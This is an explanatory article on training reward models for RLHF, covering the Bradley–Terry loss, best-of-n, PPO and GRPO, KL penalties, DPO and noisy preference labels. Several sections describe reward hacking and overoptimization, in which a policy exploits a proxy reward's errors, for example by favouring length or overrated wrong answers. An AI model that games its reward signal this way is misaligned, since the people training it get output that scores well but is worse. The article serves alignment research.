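# Improving reward model training for LLM alignment: ensembles, data quality and the choice of training signal

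## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Programmers can't write a formula to optimise for much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful tone or a summary that leaves out the right details, but people can compare two answers and say which is better. A reward model learns from a limited number of these judgements to score any answer, and developers can then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

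The language model being trained is called the policy. It can improve only as far as the reward model's scores are correct. When the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, training moves the policy towards that answer as efficiently as it does towards good ones.

### From demonstrations to scores

Most later work follows the recipe OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next token of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors.

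1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modelling.** For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several responses sampled from the company's models, mostly the fine-tuned ones. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

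Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The second step uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". He notes that "chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that response to the other, and both may be wrong. Labellers often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. The labels are expensive, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000.

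Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each labelling task by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training examples) within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step prevented this overfitting.

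The reward model starts as a language model, often the fine-tuned one from the first step. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces this last layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer with a single output. The head typically reads the hidden state at the final token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. Training adjusts the head and the network beneath it together, so what the network learned about language in pretraining carries over to judging answers. According to Lambert, developers most commonly stop after one pass through the data, again to avoid overfitting.

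### The Bradley–Terry loss

Nobody has told the network what number any response deserves. The data contain only choices, and a rule has to connect choices to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as *p* = eʳ lets the score *r* take any value, negative ones included. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r₁ then gives

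P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the network weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the label is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would give the label a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.27 for the original label and 0.73 for the reversed one. The reversed label, which contradicts the model's current scores,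 therefore moves the model almost three times as much as the original, whether or not it is correct.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, which makes them 11.5 and 10.5, leaves the probability and the loss unchanged. The added amount can also differ between prompts. For any function C(x) of the prompt *x*, the reward models r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the data equally well, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. The labels therefore don't fix the scales of different prompts relative to each other. If an answer to a cookery question scores 3 and an answer to a legal question scores 1, you can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

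Developers handle this free constant in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, which fixes one overall constant but not the separate one for each prompt. To make the scores of several reward models comparable, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a penalty equal to a small multiple of the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This penalizes scores of 11.5 and 10.5 heavily but does not penalize scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same gap.

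### Accuracy

Researchers usually check a finished reward model by measuring its accuracy on preference pairs held out of training. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks as the labels do, and random guessing gives 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on labellers they had not, which suggests that they had learned more than the preferences of particular labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no model could be expected to match every label. Larger reward models tend to be more accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues measured 65.8% for reward models with 220 million parameters and 71.4% for ones with 3 billion.

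Accuracy counts a held-out pair as correct whenever the preferred response scores higher, whether by 0.01 or by 5. It also reflects only the kinds of response those pairs contain. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the reward model will train an LLM well.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The free constant doesn't affect which response is chosen, because it is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

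Picking winners changes the distribution of answers that users see, and researchers measure the change with the KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting model; the KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a neat formula:

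KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the divergence can be derived by ranking each response by *u*, the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below it. For a single sample, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* samples ranks below a given *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability uⁿ, so the best sample's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

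At n = 64 the formula gives about 3.2 nats, which means a typical winning response is about 24 times as probable as it was under the starting model. The value grows slowly after that, reaching about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Many papers treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* increases, the formula grows without limit, but best-of-n can at most produce the better output every time, a KL divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats) from the original model. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that no two samples are the same. Long responses are each very improbable, so repeats are rare and the formula is close to exact.

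The drawback of best-of-n is that the system uses extra compute every time it answers a prompt. At n = 64, it generates 64 answers for each one it delivers.

### Reinforcement learning: PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, so the extra computation happens once, during training. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the tokens in that response more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage, and methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods.

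InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so taking several training steps on each batch of samples saves work, but doing this naively can ruin the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a limit, typically 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. On seven robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with these limits averaged 0.82 and the version without them averaged −0.39.

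PPO gets the expected reward from a second network, the value function, which is trained to predict it. For a large language model, this can require keeping another model of about the same size in memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each one is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

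Adding 10 to all four scores changes none of those advantages, so the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free drops out. The scale drops out too. Scores of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 give the same four advantages, and a group that the reward model can barely tell apart pushes the policy as hard as one with clear differences. (PPO removes the constant less exactly, to the extent that its value function predicts the average reward for each prompt correctly.)

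### What the KL penalty does, and what it leaves alone

Neither algorithm normally maximises the reward alone. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where the starting model is normally the one from supervised fine-tuning and β sets the price of moving away from it. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has it as a separate term in the GRPO objective. PPO's clipping is a different restraint. It limits the change since the last batch of samples, and a long run of small steps can still end up far from the start.

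*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained on reward alone might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Only the second reason concerns reward-model errors, and it is easy to read too much into it.

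The objective has an exact solution, which shows what happens to an error. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β).

If two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The same factors would apply to a response that really was one point better, so a penalty with β high enough to suppress the reward model's errors also suppresses real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the labelled responses often come from a model other than the policy's starting point, in which case staying near the start does not keep the policy near the reward model's training data.

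Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of a human judge. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. Smaller reward models trained on its labels supplied the proxy reward, which the policy was trained to maximise. Both rewards rise at first. Overoptimization is the later stage of training, when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, and its effect resembled stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, so it is weak evidence that a penalty never helps, though it is what one would expect from the exact solution.

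In theory, the KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose some responses get a very high score *t* by mistake. A policy that produces them with probability *c/t*, for some fixed *c*, gains about *c* in average reward. As *t* grows, these responses make up a smaller share of the policy's output, and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. The policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty, while its answers are on average no better than before. The paper also proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no ceiling.

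Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for reward models of this kind. The reassuring theorem does not quite apply either, because it requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably are not.

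### What a developer can change

If β only sets how far to trust the scores, better scores have to come from the reward model, which a developer can try to improve in four ways. The first is to correct the labels, because some contradict the judgement they should record, and the loss pushes the model strongly to fit them. The second is to choose different pairs to label. A reward model learns only from the responses shown to labellers, and it may learn to reward length or formatting when the labellers cared about substance. The third is to change the form of the feedback. A single choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the winner was or why, but a rating, a written critique or an automatic check of the answer might. The fourth is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that when one model scores an answer too highly, the others will not.

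## How reward-model errors limit the gains from RLHF

All four changes require money or compute, and their value depends on how much the reward model's errors reduce the policy's quality. Measuring that loss with human judges is expensive because an experimenter has to track true quality throughout optimisation. The differences between stages are small, so each stage needs many judgements to average out the noise.

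### A reward model in place of the human judge

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the judge with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses sampled from the policy, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

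One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10, the proxy scores the right answer highest, but larger samples include wrong answers that it scores higher. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement. This is a limit of the design, which measures how far a proxy departs from its labeller but misses any gap between the labeller and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make correlated mistakes, in which case a proxy would look more reliable when compared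 with a gold model than when compared with people.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a simple curve. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The fitted formulas are

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β·log d)

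where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel them sooner.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Its formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

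The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The team calculated KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues showed is reliable when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. At n = 60,000, every response would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion. Answers as short as "A sponge" probably aren't that rare, so for them the true divergence is lower than the calculated value.

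You can't use the two formulas to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal KL divergence, because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. At equal proxy reward the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

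Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list three alternatives to gold reward rising and then falling as *n* grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise. They recommend scoring a sample of responses once with a trusted judge and choosing the *n* at which gold reward peaks. They also tested a softer rule, which picks one of the *n* responses at random but is more likely to pick those with high scores. In one simulation, where proxy and gold rewards differed only for the top 5% of responses, the softer rule earned about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n once *n* reached roughly 50.

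### Why gold reward falls

Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, gold reward rises only half as much as proxy reward, but it keeps rising as long as proxy reward does.

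With rare, large errors, by contrast, sampling more responses can eventually reduce the gain. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except that it adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, chosen without regard to quality. Best-of-10 rarely includes an overrated response and gains 1.5 on average. Best-of-100 gains 2.3. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and the average gain drops to 1.4. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

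Gao and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. They attribute β mostly to this kind of failure, and the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's own slope to ordinary noise. They didn't test this attribution separately, but it fits the mostly light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found in two open reward models, which make rare, enormous errors a less likely cause.

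### What moves the peak

β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model grows, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from its lower β. That benefit can be large. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a gain of 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats.

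Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data always helped, but only if it was new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave substantially more.

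Developers can also collect labels in rounds, retraining the reward model on fresh responses from the current policy. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances *d* add up, splitting a run into *k* rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so new rounds would correct for drift but not for ordinary noise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Every extra round helps in the formula, so it is too optimistic beyond that point.

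### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect on α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain, and when K is below that, some of the data is wasted.

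The formula comes from a stripped-down model of RLHF. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability *p*. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards or about which prompt will come. The starting policy picks a relevant response without any knowledge of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy may use the M labels in any way at all. Its gain Δ is its average gold reward minus μ, and it satisfies

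Δ ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two short halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The KL half starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity *f*, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the starting policy. (This is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective in another form, since that logarithm is the highest value the objective can reach with reward *f* and a penalty weight of 1.) Take *f* to be t times (gold reward − μ), for any positive number *t*. Under the starting policy the gold reward is normal, and for a normal variable the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. So tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

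Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data half rests on a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore stays at μ. The policy can do no better than to pick the best relevant response among those compared, even if it somehow knew their exact rewards. Let Z be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over the relevant compared responses. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e raised to the average of tZ can't exceed the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

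tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of *t* finishes the proof.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a more general form of the KL half, which holds for any reward whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The paper also notes that no algorithm can exceed this limit. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model comes close to it. At n = 64 the divergence is about 3.2 nats, which allows a gain of at most 2.5σ, and the best of 64 normal draws averages 2.3σ above the mean.

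A developer can also come within a constant factor of the data limit if the comparisons are well chosen. The construction of Aouad and colleagues uses M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which yields a complete ranking. With M = 10,000 and every response relevant, that means ranking 141 responses, and the best of them averages 2.6σ above the mean, compared with an upper bound of 4.5σ. If the developer instead used the same 10,000 comparisons on separate pairs, with no response appearing twice, the labels would identify 10,000 responses that each beat one other but give no basis for choosing among them. The winner of a single comparison averages only 0.56σ above the mean.

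The upper bound is the same when labels are noisy, meaning the labeller picks the better response only with the Bradley–Terry probability. Noise makes the bound harder to approach, though the errors average out with enough comparisons per response. Because the bound covers every possible use of the labels, combining several reward models in this theoretical setting could bring a policy closer to the bound but could not raise it.

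The theorem doesn't explain why gold reward falls. The theorem's proxy scores each response at that response's expected gold reward given the labels, so its average score is right for every policy, and extra optimisation brings no gain but doesn't lower gold reward. Trained reward models have no such guarantee. A related selection model does produce a collapse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and the right limit on capability gives good results.

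### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. For evaluation they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of *n*, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy achieved. They then fitted the peaks from ten values of M with a curve a + b·f(M), trying four choices of *f*. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, came out as follows for best-of-n:

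| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The noise reversed about a third of the labels. Returns almost certainly diminish steeply, since growth in proportion to M or √M fits badly in every case. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the 0.6B proxy, log M fits almost as well as √log M with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and neither difference is statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fits significantly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the experiment's range, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, a graph of √log M against log M departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its height.

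The number of prompts and the number of training steps also grew with M. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The larger datasets may have helped because they were more varied, and the experiment can't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. Training took one step per 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset got one step and the largest 500. Repeated passes over the data didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that extra steps alone don't help much, but their set-up was different.

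The team did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and approximated the result of KL-penalised reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. Neither method can go much beyond 8 nats of KL from the starting policy, while a real training run could end up producing responses that the starting policy would almost never write. The advice to set K near log M is also hard to apply to PPO, which uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

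The experiment also differs from the theory in ways that make the good fit rather surprising. It used separate pairs, which in the idealised model limit the gain to 0.56σ however many there are, and it tested on new responses, about which labels in that model carry no information. The proxies improved anyway because a neural network generalises from one response to similar ones. The theory represents generalisation only through *p*, the chance that a compared response is relevant to a new prompt. The fit therefore supports the shape of the law more than the theory's explanation for it.

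### What a hundred times more data buys

If every comparison is relevant to every prompt and the KL budget is large enough, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by about 22%, because log M grows by a factor of 1.5 and the ceiling grows with its square root. The exact bound, which uses log(1 + 2M), rises 21%, from 4.5σ to 5.4σ. The all-pairs construction rises 27%, from 2.6σ to 3.3σ. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 10,000 comparisons would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons.

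The bound rises a little more when only some of the data bears on each prompt. With p = 0.01, the same hundredfold increase raises it by 37%, because the developer starts with so few relevant comparisons. The measured gains may also grow faster than these percentages, since the fitted curves include a free constant *a* that the theory lacks, and a negative *a* would make the proportional gain larger. Even so, these gains are small for a hundredfold increase in labelling cost. In the idealised model, choosing which pairs to compare matters more than collecting a hundred times as many, since the same 10,000 labels can be worth 0.56σ or 2.6σ depending on the pairs chosen.

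### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no reward model and no sampling during training. It works backwards from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward, with β again as the penalty weight, gives

reward = β·log(policy probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt.

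DPO substitutes this expression for the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant again cancels, and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit the labels.

Overoptimization occurs even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best after seeing only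 a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this, especially with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either formula. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the decline. The accuracy of the implied rewards on preference pairs was a poor predictor of the win rate.

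Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which depends only on the responses in the dataset. Take a prompt with three possible answers, initially equally likely, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and putting the remaining 98% on C, an answer no labeller has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two labelled sequences fell.

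Labelling new responses during training helps but does not prevent overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a comparison in which online direct alignment algorithms, which train on fresh samples from the policy, performed better than offline ones at a given KL divergence but still overoptimized.

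## Finding and correcting wrong preference labels

A developer can average out labelling errors in Aouad and colleagues' idealised setting, but not always in real datasets, where some errors recur on the same kinds of answer. A reward model learns these recurring errors as if they were preferences.

Researchers usually gauge how common wrong labels are by measuring how often labellers agree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from other papers, counting a choice as wrong if it contradicts a reference label. Depending on the dataset, crowd workers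 were wrong on 19–37% of pairs, AI labellers on 15–41% and reward models on 21–37%.

### Error, ambiguity and real disagreement

An agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. Three very different situations would all produce 72.6%:

- **Error.** One response is clearly better, but each labeller independently picks the wrong one 16.4% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726.
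- **Ambiguity.** The responses are close, and any labeller would choose the first one 83.6% of the time. The same person might choose differently tomorrow.
- **Disagreement.** 83.6% of labellers always prefer the first response and 16.4% always prefer the second, perhaps because they care more about brevity.

Errors need correcting, but ambiguity doesn't, because the Bradley–Terry loss allows for it. When the less popular response wins some of the time, the model learns that the gap between the two scores is small. When people really disagree, no single score suits everyone, and "correcting" the minority's labels deletes their preference from the data. Asking the same people twice would expose this disagreement, since each person would give the same answer again, and careful expert review could separate errors from ambiguity, but a developer with only one label per pair can do neither.

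Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. When Wang and colleagues had people judge the outputs of their finished policies, the judges agreed with one another 93% of the time.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose labellers press the wrong button on a random fraction ε of pairs. If people truly prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, the data will show A winning with probability

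q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, q is 0.7. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a Bradley–Terry gap of log(q/(1 − q)) = 0.85, smaller than the true gap of log(p/(1 − p)) = 2.20, but it still ranks A above B. Rearranging the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of one half as p whenever ε is below one half.

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With a quarter of the labels reversed, no response can win more than 75% of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed log 3, or 1.10. A true gap of 4.39, twice the one above, becomes 1.07. The labels therefore preserve the order of the responses but lose most of the difference between a clear win and an overwhelming one.

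Random flips also increase the number of votes needed to tell which of two responses is better. That number grows roughly as 1/(q − ½)², where q is the probability that a vote picks the better response, so flipping 25% of votes multiplies it by at least four. If the same factor applied to reward-model training, 10,000 comparisons would be as informative as 2,500 without flips, which would lower the achievable gain by only about 8% under the √log M law.

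In experiments, reward models tolerate this kind of noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels. Making half the labels arbitrary lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, only from 84.3% to 75.7%. Making all of them arbitrary lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance.

Many researchers simulate label noise with random flips, the mildest kind of noise for a given error rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random, and some ensemble experiments covered later do the same to 25% of pairs.

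### Flips that depend on the answers can reverse the order

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate, on the grounds that people make more mistakes on some content than on other content. The formula for *q* stays the same, but ε varies from pair to pair. Suppose labellers skim long answers and mislabel 60% of the pairs in which the better answer is long. A true preference of 0.9 then appears as 0.42 in those pairs, and the reward model learns that the worse answer is better, an error that more data of the same kind reinforces.

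Uneven label noise can reverse the ranking of two responses even if every flip rate is below one half. Say A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so A is the best of the three. If labellers flip 30% of the A–C pairs but only 5% of the B–C pairs, A will beat C in 66% of the labels and B will beat C in 77%. Unless the dataset also compares A with B directly, the reward model will score B above A. Reward models constantly compare responses that no labeller has seen side by side, so uneven noise matters even when most labels on every pair are right.

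### Ten reward models vote on each label

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by comparing the labels with the scores of ten reward models. They trained all ten from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same data, shuffled differently each time. A pair's preference strength is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. A negative strength means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the response the labeller rejected.

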